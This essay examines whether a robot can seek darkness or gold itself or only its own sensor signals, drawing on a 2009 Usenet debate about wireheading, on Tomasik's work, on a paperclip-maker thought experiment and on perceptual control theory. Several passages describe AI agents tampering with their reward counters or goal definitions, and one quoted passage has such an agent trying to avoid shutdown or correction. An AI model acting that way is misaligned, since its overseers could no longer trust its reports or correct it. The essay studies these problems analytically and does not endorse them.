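# Can a Robot Seek Gold or Darkness Itself, or Only a Signal That Stands for It?

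## A robot that seeks the dark, and the question it raises

People usually describe a machine's goal by naming something outside the machine. They say that a thermostat keeps a house warm, or that a prospecting robot looks for gold. But the house and the gold affect what the machine does only through its sensors. The machine acts on the sensor readings and whatever it computes from them. Those readings can be wrong, and someone can change them on purpose. So engineers, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether a machine can have a goal about the world itself, or whether it only pursues its own readings.

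On 30 May 2009, Curt Welch, a self-described advocate of reinforcement learning, posed the question with a simple example on the Usenet newsgroup comp.ai.philosophy. He was writing in a thread that Tim Tyler had started two days earlier, *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem*. In the example, someone tries to build a robot that wants to be in the dark. The robot needs light sensors to measure how dark it is, and it can then learn which of its movements make things darker. But Welch wrote that the resulting machine "wants" the output of its light sensors to be low. If it found a way to keep that output low, it would have achieved its true goal, and it would be "happy" even in direct sunlight.

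The quotation marks are Welch's. Nothing in the example depends on the robot feeling anything. The dispute is over what its behaviour aims at.

### How the example arose

The argument began with *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, a blog post by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on the limits of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number, the *reward signal*, and training makes the actions that brought higher numbers more likely. The post gives the example of a program from the company DeepMind that plays Atari games. The program chooses the controller inputs, receives the game score as its reward, and learns to play many of the games very well.

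In the passage that Tyler quoted, Goertzel objected that a reward-seeker plans for a future that it will consider good once it gets there. One way to reach such a future is for the reward-seeker to change itself so that it will consider that future good. *A Response to Ben Goertzel's blog post on Reinforcement Learning* (Welch, 2009) describes the thought experiment that opened Goertzel's post, a button that gives whoever presses it the ultimate orgasm and does terrible harm to the rest of humanity. Some people, including Goertzel's daughter, immediately said they would not press it. Tyler read Goertzel as holding that human beings are not reinforcement learners at all.

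Welch thought people were purely reward-seekers. On this view, every human goal can be translated into maximising reward, and people turn down the button only because a lifetime of earlier rewards has trained them to. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) discuss a related idea, the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximisation of a reward signal. They count it among three dogmas that have shaped modern reinforcement learning, and ask whether it belongs in the foundations of the field. The hypothesis is about how goals can be described, but Welch went further and thought that intelligence is reward-seeking.

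Tyler agreed that brains learn from reward, but not that they must therefore seek reward. On 29 May Tyler proposed a machine that believes its purpose is to collect gold. Its designer would fix the belief by giving it a prior probability of 1. A reasoner that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability will keep any belief it started out certain of, whatever evidence comes in. The next day Tyler added that an agent that wants gold atoms wants an external state, while pleasure is in its mind. Welch replied that the wanting of gold had to be in the machine's mind as well, or it could not work, and offered the dark-seeking robot as a simpler case of the same thing.

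Neither Welch nor Tyler had a machine to show as evidence. Welch said several times that only working AI hardware would settle the question. Tyler granted that a demonstration would be the most convincing evidence, but wanted people to work the question out before anyone built machine intelligence.

In *The Wirehead Problem*, a talk on the same subject, Tyler imagines a superintelligence with the task of cooling the planet. Its makers give it access to a range of thermometers and tell it to minimise their readings. The machine may notice that it does best by immersing the thermometers in liquid nitrogen, which leaves the planet as warm as before. The makers cared about the planet's temperature but gave the machine a *proxy*, a quantity that it pursues in place of the intended one and that can diverge from it. Because they explicitly asked for low readings, the example shows only that a careless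 instruction can lead a machine to pursue the readings instead of the intended temperature. It does not establish Welch's claim about the dark robot, which is much stronger because it would apply to any instruction.

### From the room to the wheels

Both examples rely on the same chain of causes. The brightness of the room is the *external state*. Some of the light falls on a photocell, which turns it into a voltage, the *sensor signal*. The robot's computer uses this signal, and perhaps a memory of earlier ones, to set an *internal representation*, such as a stored value for how dark this corner of the room is. The stored value helps determine the current in the motors. The wheels turn, the robot rolls into the shadow of a table, less light reaches the photocell, and the process repeats.

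A lamp across the room is a *distal*, or far, cause of the signal, and the light on the face of the photocell is a *proximal*, or near, cause. The signal usually follows the lamp well enough, but tape over the photocell will also lower the signal, and a broken wire may too. A robot with access to its own memory could overwrite the stored value without changing the signal. If a builder leaves out the stored value and wires the photocell straight to the motors, it is debatable whether the robot has an internal representation of anything.

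More capable machines have a *world model*, an internal account of how the world is and how it would change under different actions. According to *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), a reinforcement learner without a model tends to repeat whatever brought reward in similar situations, while one with a model projects a sequence of actions forward and chooses by the outcomes it anticipates. A dark-seeking robot whose world model covered the room, the light switch and its own photocell could work out that flipping the switch would darken the room, and just as easily that taping over the photocell would lower its reading but leave the room bright.

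To choose between those two forecasts, the robot needs a way to score them. A *utility function* is a rule that scores outcomes. It may score the sensor signal or the state of the room as represented in the world model. A designer may also define it as a score for the actual room, but the robot will still have to estimate that score from the information inside it. Tomasik (2014) makes a similar distinction between simple reinforcement learners that optimise raw input and more sophisticated agents whose goals refer to their beliefs about the external world. A utility function differs from a reward signal, which is a number the learner receives during training, because it can also score outcomes that have not happened and may never happen.

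A signal can stop matching what it stands for even when no sensor is involved. Tyler's talk includes a machine that is supposed to find as many prime numbers as possible, and its utility function refers to a counter of the primes it has found so far. The machine could raise the counter without testing any numbers.

This is *wireheading*, which means directly raising the signal that measures success without bringing about what the signal was meant to measure. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that electrically stimulating certain regions of a rat's brain through a wire acts as a reward, and the science-fiction writer Larry Niven later coined the word. Tyler describes rats in such experiments pressing a bar for the current over long periods, during which they lose their normal interest in food, water and sex. Tyler also counts drug addiction as wireheading, and sees a similar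 corruption in counterfeiting, where someone gets money without doing the productive work that society meant it to encourage.

In machines, the worry is that the learner will tamper with whatever does the scoring. The Atari player can only press buttons in a game. According to *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, a strong enough learner that was not confined in this way could modify its reward "sensor" to report the maximum forever, and then try to avoid being shut down or changed back. Whether capable machines would do this was still in dispute some years after the newsgroup exchange. Yampolskiy surveyed the literature in 2013 and judged the problem unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain capacity, although many believed such machines would choose not to wirehead. A year later Tomasik leaned the other way, suggesting that many agents may avoid wireheading, either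 because they are too dumb to know how or because they are smart enough to see that it would serve their current goals badly. Tomasik called the argument speculative and expected experience with real AI systems to test it.

Suppose the robot in the sunshine has put tape over its photocell. Whether this makes it a wirehead depends on what its builder wanted. If the builder wanted a robot that finds dark rooms, it has cheated. If the builder wanted to protect a delicate photocell from light, the tape is a good solution. The robot, the tape and the reading are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the reading which one is true.

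### Four questions

In a few sentences, Welch moves from the robot's need for light sensors to a conclusion about what the robot really wants. This step raises at least four separate questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the next.

Whether the robot needs an internal stand-in for what it seeks is a question about mechanism. Gold on the far side of a hill cannot pull a robot's arm towards it, so something in the robot has to vary with the gold, or at least with signs of gold. It is less obvious how complex that something has to be. It could be a voltage on a wire, a stored estimate or a detailed map of the hill, and one might hesitate to call the voltage a representation.

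Philosophers call what a stand-in is about its *content*, and the content determines when the representation is correct and when it is mistaken. Suppose the robot enters a certain memory state when it is in the dark. That state might be about the reading being low, the photocell being in shade, or the room being dark. When somebody turns off the lamp, all three are true, and the robot's ordinary behaviour fits any of them. With tape over the photocell, the reading is low and the photocell is in shade, but the room is bright. If a wire breaks in a lit room and the voltage drops to zero, only the reading being low is true. Whether the robot has made a mistake in these cases depends on which content its state has, and settling that takes more argument than pointing out that the state is inside the robot.

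*Can the machine tell success from the appearance of success?* This is a question about evidence. Welch imagined a robot with a hard-wired gold detector that its makers had tested only on lumps of gold. In the field, the robot passes over gold dust and collects fool's gold. A human prospector can make the same mistake. A machine that can't tell gold from fool's gold is different from one that is indifferent to the difference, even though both may bring back the same load until someone gives them a better test.

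Even if machines can have goals about the world, a designer still has to give a particular machine the intended one. Arbital's *Environmental goals* illustrates the difficulty with a designer who wants a machine to put one apricot on a plate. The machine has two inputs, a video picture of the room and a reward that someone watching sends by pressing a button. Its training depends directly on those inputs, not directly on the apricot. Tyler raises the same problem with the thermometers, asking how to tell the machine to minimise the temperature and not some proxy for it. Part of Tyler's answer is that the machine needs a sophisticated understanding of its goal, including what temperature means and how people measure it.

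Researchers have since worked on this last question under several names. *Half-baked idea*, an informal proposal for a way to learn such goals, lists environmental goals, the pointers problem, ontology identification and eliciting latent knowledge. An *ontology* here is the set of things and properties that a world model uses to describe the world. A machine that has learned its own ontology may have no single item for what the designer calls gold, a difficulty that neither side raised in 2009.

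Welch and Tyler were closer on the first of these questions than the heated thread suggests. Tyler wrote on 30 May that the gold collector would have an internal reward counter, like any other learner. They disagreed about whether the counter had to be the collector's goal.

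## The argument that a machine can only want its own signals

Welch developed the argument over several long replies to Tyler at the end of May 2009, and never set it out in one place. Arranged as steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Only states inside a machine can move its wheels or arms.
2. So a machine can pursue something outside itself only if something inside it represents that thing.
3. So the machine acts to give this internal representation a certain value, such as a high count of gold or a low measure of light.
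4. That value is therefore the machine's real goal, and the gold or the darkness is only the usual way of getting it.
5. A machine that understood how it worked would realise this, and would produce the value directly if it could.

Welch explained the middle steps most clearly with the gold collector, asking Tyler how such a robot would decide whether to turn left or right. To compare the two turns, it would need an internal estimate of how much gold each was likely to bring. Welch then asked how anyone could suggest that the robot's real goal was not to maximise that estimate. Once the robot learned how it itself worked, Welch argued, it would use the word "gold" for the signal instead of for shiny yellow rocks.

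### From inner causes to inner goals

Nobody in the thread denied that only internal states move the machine, and the claim is hard to dispute. The same is true of people. When someone reaches for a glass of water, nerve signals move the arm, not the water. If this fact alone showed that machines can want only their own signals, it would show the same about us. Welch accepted that consequence. Anyone who doesn't has a reason to look for a mistake later in the list.

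The claim that the robot needs an internal stand-in is nearly as secure. Philosophers disagree about what makes an inner state stand for one thing and not another, but a robot that plans a route to gold it can't currently detect must carry some record of where the gold might be. Welch described this record to Tyler as an "internal representation of the external state". On that description, the gold still matters because the representation is about the gold.

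The argument stops referring to gold at its third step because "acts to give the representation a certain value" can mean two things. A navigator, for example, marks a ship's position on a chart with a pencil cross, steers by it, and stops the engines when it reaches the harbour. In one sense, the cross directs everything the navigator does, and those actions end up moving it. But the navigator isn't trying to get the cross to the harbour, which could be done by erasing it and redrawing it there while the ship was still at sea.

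A machine might be like the navigator, or it might be one for which redrawing the cross would do just as well. Welch's dark-seeking robot, as Welch described it, is of the second kind. Its behaviour depends only on the light reading, so covering its photocell works as well as a dark room. The same may be true of many simple robots. But the first two steps of the argument don't show that it is true of all machines, because those steps apply equally to the navigator.

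The step to the machine's "real goal" has a different weakness, because Welch used the phrase in several senses. When Tyler proposed making an agent that does not want only pleasure, Welch called this an oxymoron, arguing that pleasure is by definition whatever the agent wants. If so, an agent that wants gold takes pleasure in gold, and the definition gives no reason to think it wants a signal.

Tyler also suggested that if an agent says its goal is to convert people to Catholicism, and its actions fit, we should take seriously that this may be its goal. Welch answered that "the behavior is the definition of the goal". By this standard, a robot that keeps digging for gold when it could easily alter its own counter has gold as its goal. Welch then added that the agent had learned the behaviour only because it raised an internal reward. That may be true, but it is a claim about how the agent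 came to behave this way. Someone who learned to love music because a parent praised them for practising may not be playing for praise thirty years later.

It is also somewhat unclear what "the machine" refers to. In a post of 5 June, Welch told Tyler that the human body as a whole has the natural goal of survival, while the learning system inside the brain has only the goal of maximising reward and treats the rest of the body as part of its surroundings. Welch suggested that people think of their hair and fingernails as less a part of themselves than their hands because hair and nails have no pain sensors. But if the whole and one of its parts can have different goals, we need a reason to call the part's goal the real one. Tyler thought Welch was assuming the conclusion, and at this step that seems right.

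### What does the scoring and what gets scored

Any machine that chooses between plans needs a way to score them. A scorer inside the machine gives each plan a number, and the machine takes the plan with the highest one. Concluding from this that the machine seeks high numbers confuses the scorer with what it scores.

Suppose a gold-collecting robot can either dig or overwrite its counter. Digging will yield 10 nuggets and a counter reading of 10, while overwriting will yield no nuggets and a reading of 1,000. A robot that picks the plan with the highest forecast reading compares 10 with 1,000 and overwrites the counter. A robot that picks the plan with the most forecast nuggets compares 10 with 0 and digs. Both robots compute their numbers internally and choose the plan with the higher number. The second robot also forecasts that overwriting would make the counter read 1,000, but it doesn't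 use that forecast to score plans.

Tomasik (2014) describes nearly the same pair of agents. Each considers rewriting the part of its code that reports reward so that it always reports the maximum. One aims for a high report and reasons that the rewrite is the quickest and surest way to get it. The other expects that the rewrite would make it stop changing the outside world, which is a very bad result by its current values. Tomasik suggests, "crudely", that the difference is one of timing. An agent that scores an action with the machinery that will exist afterward can raise the score by changing that machinery, but an agent that scores the action beforehand, with the machinery it already has, cannot.

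So the fact that a machine maximises an internal estimate doesn't show that the estimate is its goal. A given engineer may still have built a robot whose goal is the estimate. Tomasik assumes at first that the agent's beliefs and utility function stay fixed, then points out that a real AI would have to modify itself to get smarter. It could corrupt its goals by accident while doing so. A robot can also get stuck without tampering with anything, as in Tomasik's example of a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a lightbulb forever. Its scoring rule is intact but too crude for what its makers wanted.

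Two weeks later, in a post of 15 June further down Tyler's thread, Welch came close to the same distinction but didn't apply it to the earlier argument. Welch separated the reward signal from anything the machine can feel. In Welch's example, an engineer connects a heat sensor in a robot's finger only to the reward system. The robot will gradually learn to keep its hand out of fires, but it won't know why. It will pull its hand back if it sees the hand in a flame, but it won't react if someone holds a match to its finger out of sight, because it can't feel heat. To make the robot feel the heat, the engineer must also connect the sensor to an ordinary sensory input.

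In this picture, reward changes how the machine responds to its senses, but the machine does not detect the reward, so it is odd to describe reward as what the robot is trying to get. If the robot avoids anything, it avoids the sight of its hand in the fire. Welch could reply that a clever enough machine could find out about its reward signal indirectly, from "full schematics and source code", as Welch had put it to Tyler in May. The last step of the argument concerns whether the machine would then care about the signal.

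### What a machine would do with the truth about itself

Welch at first claimed that AIs that understand what they are, and are physically able to wirehead themselves, "simply _will_" do so, because that is what their designers built them to do. Welch compared them to an ape that gets one M&M each time it presses a button on a box. The ape comes to treat button-pressing as its purpose, but if it discovers that smashing the box with a rock yields 10,000 M&Ms, it will give up the button at once. Welch thought it made no difference whether the box was inside or outside the ape. Tyler replied that the right comparison was with an ape that wants to press the button. Nature has made apes prefer sweets, but a machine's designer can choose what the machine prefers.

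The ape example is weak support for Welch's conclusion. It shows that the ape wanted the M&Ms and pressed the button to get them, and M&Ms are things in the world, just as gold is. An ape that smashes the box to get the M&Ms has found a better way to reach an external goal. To support Welch's conclusion, the ape would have to ignore the M&Ms and look for a way to stimulate its own brain.

Tyler's main reply was that a machine can have a reward counter and still regard it as an "implementation detail", to be replaced if it interferes with the real goal. Tyler's example was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which judged positions with a utility function that Tyler said had 8,000 components. A version of Deep Blue that could improve itself would want to change that function wherever a change would make it play better chess. This makes sense only if the machine has some idea of playing better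 chess that is separate from its current scores. If its goal were high scores, it would have a reason to inflate them but no reason to make them more accurate.

Deep Blue had no such idea of its own purpose, and someone would have had to supply one. But engineers do replace bad scoring functions with better ones, and the task does not seem to require a human engineer. A machine with a goal of this kind could know everything about its counter. Tyler argued that once it understood that its makers had built it to collect gold, it would see wireheading as failure. Welch thought the same discovery would reveal "the truth about what gold really was". Tyler answered that the truth was that the makers wanted gold, so a machine that chased its counter would have a serious design fault.

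I would not give much weight to either appeal to what the machine was "really" for.

 

A designer's intention does not determine what the machine aims at, because if it did, there would be no design faults. The way a counter works does not determine it either, for the reasons already given.

Tyler also had a cruder reply, which was to give the machine a belief about its purpose with a prior probability of 1. If such a machine looked into its own brain and saw a counter going up, it would explain the counter away, perhaps as an illusion created by the devil. This would make the machine stubborn, but it isn't clear that it would make it want gold. A machine could be certain that its makers meant it to collect gold and still have no desire to do so. Tyler's other reply, about the counter, is better because it doesn't require the machine to be wrong about anything.

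Welch raised practical objections to fixing a belief. Welch defined intelligence as the ability to change one's behaviour in response to rewards, so freezing any belief removes some intelligence. The same connection weights in a neural network contribute to a huge number of behaviours, so freezing one belief could partly freeze a million others. The parts that can still learn might also find a way around the frozen part. If engineers fixed a robot's right arm so that it always waved at people, the left arm might learn to handcuff it. Tyler answered that animals combine fixed reflexes with learning, that an agent could be retrained after the belief was fixed to recover lost abilities, and that engineers would need to succeed only once because they could then copy the result.

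Welch had a related worry that "don't wirehead yourself" is too abstract for anyone to build in. Engineers could make a robot avoid opening its own head, Welch wrote, but it might program another machine to do the job, or arrive at the same idea under a different name. Tyler replied that engineers need to build in only the goal, because a machine with a clear goal would avoid wireheading, since it would get less done. This seems right, but engineers would still have to specify the goal, which may be just as abstract.

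On 31 May Tyler compared the dark-seeking robot to a person who wants to avoid sunburn. That person could put on a blindfold, use hypnosis to forget the time of day, and sit in the sun without knowing it. Tyler argued that nobody would do this, because the person understands that the goal is to avoid getting burned, not to be in a particular sensory state. Welch could reply that sunburn hurts, so the person is only avoiding a later signal. But many people would still refuse even if they could take a painkiller. They judge the plan before they carry it out, while they still know what the sun will do to their skin.

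In Tyler's other example that day, someone offers a robot a pill, with good evidence that it will raise the robot's internal measure of success to the maximum, and the robot indignantly refuses to take drugs. Tyler asked why this should be impossible, and pointed out that a programmer could produce the refusal with a hand-written subroutine. That is true, but it weakens the example, because a robot with a canned response to pills might still accept an injection. To show that it cares about gold, the robot would have to refuse forms of the offer that no programmer had anticipated.

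Welch had already conceded to Tyler on 29 May, in the same post as the argument about turning left or right, that implementation details matter. Even if the robot understood that its real goal was the internal measure, it would keep collecting gold if real gold was the only way to raise that measure. Similarly, a program that runs inside a video game with no connection to the outside could not reach its own reward signal, so it would not wirehead.

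After this concession, the useful question about any particular machine is what it would do if it could raise its measure without real gold. As long as real gold is the only way to raise it, "it wants gold" and "it wants the measure" predict exactly the same behaviour. Machines could differ in what they would do if they had another way, but the general argument was supposed to give the same answer for all of them.

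Welch's own case suggests that even a reward-seeker that knows what it is won't automatically wirehead. Welch claimed to know "for a fact" that pleasure was the goal, but told Tyler that a lifetime of conditioned desires would prevent any wish to wirehead for a long time. Welch also pointed out that reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so a learner that has never tampered with its reward has never had tampering reinforced, though it might still work out the value of tampering by association with things it has tried. Whether a reward-seeker tampers with its reward may therefore depend on its history.

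By 31 May Welch had noticed the change, writing that "my position on the wirehead problem continues to soften". Welch could not prove that the problem was unavoidable, and counted about five possible ways around it that had already come up in the discussion with Tyler. One was to build the machine so that any attempt to open its brain would destroy it. Another was to let a society of AIs reset any member that went bad. Welch still thought wireheading was an inherent problem of intelligence and would get worse as machines became more intelligent.

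### A paperclip maker in the Game of Life

In 2012, commenters in an online discussion argued over an imaginary machine simple enough that we can say exactly what it computes. It exists in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a fixed rule determines which cells will be on next, based on how many of each cell's eight neighbours are on now. Some patterns travel across the grid, and the best known is a small one called a glider. Patterns can also work as computers, so a program can exist inside this world, with a memory made of the same cells as everything else.

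The machine's job is to fill the grid with paperclips, meaning copies of some chosen pattern. It has a complete description of its world, including itself. For each possible output in turn, it tries to prove that writing that output to a certain register would lead to many paperclips. When it finds a proof, it writes the output and halts. The register is connected to whatever the machine uses to act on the grid, so writing the output produces the paperclips.

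One commenter objected that the definition of the goal is made of cells in the grid. Some output from the machine might launch a glider that hits those cells and changes them so that the goal counts as achieved. The commenter insisted that this is a valid solution, and that the designer's dislike of it gives the machine no reason to reject it. A test inside a machine can come out true because the grid is full of paperclips, or because something has altered the test or its inputs, and it is unclear why the machine would prefer the first.

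The defenders replied that the machine is only looking for a number that satisfies an equation, like a program that searches for a positive whole number whose square is 49. Even if printing 5 would cause someone to edit the program so that it looked for the square root of 25, the program won't print 5, because 5 does not solve its current equation. In the same way, the paperclip maker can perfectly predict the glider's path and the resulting change to the goal definition. But its model distinguishes the paperclips on the grid from the machine's internal representation of them, and the goal refers to the paperclips. The predicted future contains a damaged computer and no paperclips, so the machine moves on to the next output.

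This answers the original objection. It is also a counterexample to the general argument, because everything that drives this machine's behavior is internal, and it still has no reason to change its own goal definition.

The objector then asked whether the machine could distinguish two states of the world that produce the same state of its map. In the objector's example, a family copies a dying relative's mind into an indistinguishable robot body. Some people would call this a rescue, while others would say that the person is dead and the family has made a substitute for its own comfort. According to the objector, each side is solving the problem in its own map. The objector granted that a map could separate a glider strike from a grid full of paperclips, but argued that an enormous number of other world states would still produce the same state of that map.

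That is correct, and it matters for any machine outside a toy world. A machine will be indifferent between states its model can't distinguish, and it may settle for the wrong one. But this is a different problem from wireheading. Tomasik gives the example of an animal that responds to a convincing artificial sweetener as if it were sugar. A person with a richer model of the world knows that both exist and can read the label. The animal's failure to tell the two substances apart doesn't show that it was after a state of its own brain. If it had been, taking the sweetener for sugar would not be a mistake that a label could correct.

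The paperclip maker is a limited model of a robot because it knows everything about its world, acts once, and never has to sense anything or revise its beliefs. A real machine is a small part of the world it describes and can't hold a complete description. The defender who proposed the paperclip maker suggested that its one action could be to build a second machine that does sense and learn, but agreed that this was unsatisfying, since nobody in the discussion could say how the second machine should work. The objector thought the design was closer to a specialised search program with its output connected to the world, and that wireheading is a problem for systems that can improve themselves. The example shows that a machine can have a goal beyond its own signals, but it provides little evidence about how easily engineers could build one that learns.

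### People as the test case

Both men thought people were good evidence. Tyler considered the human brain a huge reinforcement-learning system, and pointed out that many people don't want to wirehead. Welch replied that nobody has ever had the chance to do it properly. Drugs are expensive and wear off, so for most people they are a poor way to maximise lifetime reward. Welch expected that "we would be in trouble" if a single pill gave a permanent high. Tyler thought drugs were already a good enough test, since they reproduce the problem in some people but not others.

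Philosophers had been arguing about the human case for much longer. In his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), the English bishop Joseph Butler replied to the view that people only ever seek their own pleasure. He argued that appetites are for external things, such as food, and that getting these things brings pleasure only because we already have an appetite for them. So the pleasure of satisfying a desire can't be what every desire is for, because it depends on an existing desire for something else.

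Butler's argument implies that the gold collector's satisfaction at finding gold presupposes an interest in gold. In Welch's account of learning, the reward comes first and the interest follows. In one example in Tyler's thread, Welch imagines a robot that starts out twitching at random and gets a reward whenever someone charges its battery. It comes to "like" the charger, the cord and the people who plug it in, because they regularly precede the reward. Butler's argument therefore doesn't show that a reward-learner must start out with an external goal, but it does fit the robot later, once it will cross a room to look at its charger.

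The American philosopher Robert Nozick described a case closer to the permanent pill in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they like. While they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, they believe they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life, and took this to show that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. For example, we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

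Tomasik uses a modified version of Nozick's experience machine, which makes people believe that they, their families and the world are all perfectly happy. Tomasik explains people's refusal to plug in with a utility function that has several terms. Plugging in would score very well on the term for one's own happiness, but people can see by their present values that it would leave nobody to look after their children or friends. Once inside, they would not be troubled, because they would think everything was fine. The choice again scores differently before and after it changes the person scoring it. Nozick's version is a harder test in one respect, because it lets everyone else plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

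Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, suspected that people might refuse the experience machine simply because they prefer the life they already have. He asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could either stay connected or return to reality. When told that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay, compared with 50% when told they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco and 46% when told nothing about their real lives.

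If people valued contact with reality above everything else, far more participants should have chosen to leave the machine, especially for Monaco. De Brigard's results therefore weaken Nozick's argument, and some of the reluctance to plug in probably comes from attachment to a familiar life. But the results also don't fit well with the view that people care only about experience. In the version that said nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to give up a life they knew for one they knew nothing about, and the story gave them no reason to do so except that the other life was real. The simplest reading is that people care about reality to some extent and will trade it against other things. The participants were small groups of students answering a hypothetical question, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

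Welch would probably not have accepted survey answers as evidence anyway. Welch told Tyler that what people say about their goals is learned behaviour and often has little to do with why they act. Welch also claimed to have virtually no long-term goals. Another participant, Neil Rickert, replied that Welch's frequent posting in the newsgroup suggested otherwise. Welch admitted that this was a good point, but explained that the remark was about goals people put into words, and that the forces that really drive people lie deeper.

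This has some merit, since people are often wrong about their own motives, but it makes the claim about reward very hard to test on people. On this account, someone who stays in the machine is seeking reward, and someone who leaves was trained to leave by a lifetime of earlier rewards. Because the account fits both choices equally well, neither supports it, and Tyler's non-wireheading humans can't count against it.

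## What a simple control loop controls

Claims about what people really want are hard to test, partly because we can't change the causes of a person's behaviour one at a time. We can easily do that with a simple machine.

A small robot that avoids light might have one photocell and one rule, which is to keep rolling while the reading is 10 or more and to stop when it falls below 10. Engineers call this a feedback loop, because what the robot does changes its next input. Suppose the reading equals the light level at the robot, and the robot starts in a patch of sunlight with a level of 80. The program compares 80 with 10 and runs the motors. The robot rolls to a dimmer spot, where the reading is 45, and the program compares again. Under a table the reading is 9, and the motors stop. If someone shines a torch under the table, the reading goes up and the robot rolls until it reaches another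 shadow.

If a lens that passes only half the light is placed over the photocell, the reading is half the true level. It reaches 10 when the true level is 20, so the robot stops in a spot about twice as bright as before. If someone then takes the lens off, the reading jumps from just under 10 to just under 20 and the robot moves away, although the light in the room has not changed.

A *controlled variable* is a quantity that a feedback system keeps near a set value despite disturbances. Without the lens, both the reading and the light at the robot qualify, because they rise and fall together. The lens changes the reading that a given level of light produces. The robot then brings the reading back to its usual value while the light settles at a different level, so by this definition the robot controls the reading and not the light.

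Welch's conclusion about real goals is close to right for a machine this simple. But a loop can control a signal without any tendency to wirehead. Even with an arm and a roll of tape, this robot would keep rolling and leave its photocell uncovered. Its program connects the reading only to the wheels, and it has no way to predict or discover that tape lowers the reading.

The arithmetic of a heater shows how strongly a loop can hold its reading. Suppose someone sets a heater to 20 degrees, and it adds 50 degrees of warmth for every degree by which the reading falls short. Call the reading *p*, and let *d* be what the reading would be with the heater off. Then

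*p* = *d* + 50 × (20 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*d* + 1,000) / 51.

The reading settles at 19.7 on a cold day with *d* at 5, and at 19.9 on a milder day with *d* at 15. The weather differs by 10 degrees but the reading by only 0.2, because the heater contributes 14.7 degrees on the cold day and 4.9 on the milder one.

Suppose that on the cold day someone puts a candle beside the sensor. The candle warms the sensor by 3 degrees but barely warms the room. The reading settles at 19.8, and 3 degrees of that come from the candle, so the room is at 16.8, nearly 3 degrees colder than before. Someone who didn't know about the heater would conclude that lighting the candle cooled the room.

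### Powers's test

The American control theorist William Powers built a theory of human and animal behaviour on loops like these. *Living Control Systems* (1989), a collection of his papers, argues that behaviour is the control of perceptual input. Psychologists had usually treated perceptions as causes and actions as effects. According to Powers, an organism varies its actions to keep its perceptions near values set inside it, called reference signals. A driver on a windy road turns the wheel one way and then the other to keep the view of the car in its lane constant.

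Powers's claim is compatible with control of the world, although it can sound like Welch's argument. *DEMO1*, Powers's 1990 tutorial, describes control as bringing some aspect of the outside world to a specific state. Because of unexpected disturbances, no single action will always do this, so the system has to sense the result and adjust. The driver uses perception to keep the car on the road. In this theory, "perception" also includes quantities that a nervous system computes from many sensations. Higher loops in a hierarchy set the reference signals for lower ones.

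Powers (1993) conceded that perceptual control theory was still a minority position after 40 years. But the math of feedback applies to heaters and robots whether or not the theory is right about people.

Powers also proposed a way to find out what a system controls, called the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses a variable, predicts how a disturbance would change it if nothing opposed the change, and applies the disturbance. If the variable changes as much as predicted, the system isn't controlling it. If it changes much less, the experimenter looks for the action that cancelled the disturbance, and checks that the cancelling stops when the system can't sense the variable.

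In Powers's favourite demonstration, an experimenter and a volunteer hold opposite ends of two rubber bands knotted together, and the volunteer agrees to keep the knot over a dot. When the experimenter pulls back, the volunteer pulls back too to keep the knot in place, though an onlooker might think the volunteer is copying the experimenter's hand. If someone hides the knot but leaves both hands in view, the volunteer can still copy the hand but can no longer keep the knot over the dot.

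The experimenter can interfere at different points between the room and the light-avoiding robot's program. The table gives the values at which the robot comes to rest, rounded to the threshold.

| What the experimenter does | Light at the robot | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a blind across the room, leaving the robot's shadow as it was | 10 | 10 |
| Points a lamp at the robot | 10, after it moves | 10 |
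| Fits the half-light lens before the robot sets out | 20 | 10 |
| Adds 4 to the signal on the wire from the photocell | 6 | 10 |

The robot controls the number that reaches its program, since only that number comes out the same every time. It doesn't control the brightness of the whole room, because it does nothing about the blind. Its movement away from the lamp is consistent with controlling the light where it stands, but the lens and the altered wire rule that out. To control the light itself, the robot would have to notice the lens and remove it or correct for it, which would require another source of information.

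A household thermostat gives the same result. An open window changes the temperature of the room and the sensor together, and the thermostat counteracts both changes. A candle near the sensor warms it but barely warms the room, which shows that the thermostat controls the sensor's temperature, not the room's. On a workbench, where an experimenter can warm or cool the sensor, the same device looks like a switch that responds to a stimulus. It becomes part of a control loop only when its switch can affect the temperature it senses.

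The Roomba is a robot vacuum cleaner. The owner of an early model described how an optical sensor in its dust intake detects unusually dirty patches, which the machine then goes over until they are no longer filthy. If someone sprinkles more dirt on such a patch, the Roomba stays longer, so it controls something like heavy dirt under its intake. But it does not respond to dirt scattered in a corner it has already left, and it stops when the battery runs down or someone switches it off, not when the room is clean. The owner wants a clean room and uses the Roomba to get one, but by this test the Roomba itself does not have that goal.

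The owner thought a better version of the machine could keep cleaning until it estimated that the room was clean enough. With a more sensitive dust detector and a program that made sure it covered the whole floor, it could base this estimate on the time since it last picked up any dust. No single sensor provides that estimate. A feedback loop always works through some internal quantity, then, but that quantity need not be a raw sensor reading, and it may track a large and distant part of the world quite well.

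The test can also distinguish the light-avoiding robot from the agent in the *dark room problem*. This problem comes from the free energy principle, a theory that describes perception and action as ways of reducing surprise. An agent whose only goal was to minimise its prediction errors could sit in a dark room, where the lack of stimuli makes everything perfectly predictable (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019, *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*). Real animals don't do this. Baltieri and Buckley, who studied the problem with a simulated agent, attribute the paradox mainly to the assumption that agents should encode accurate models of the world. The agent in the dark room problem goes into the dark only because darkness is predictable. If someone played random noises in the dark room, that agent would have a reason to leave for a bright, silent one, while a robot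 with only a photocell would stay.

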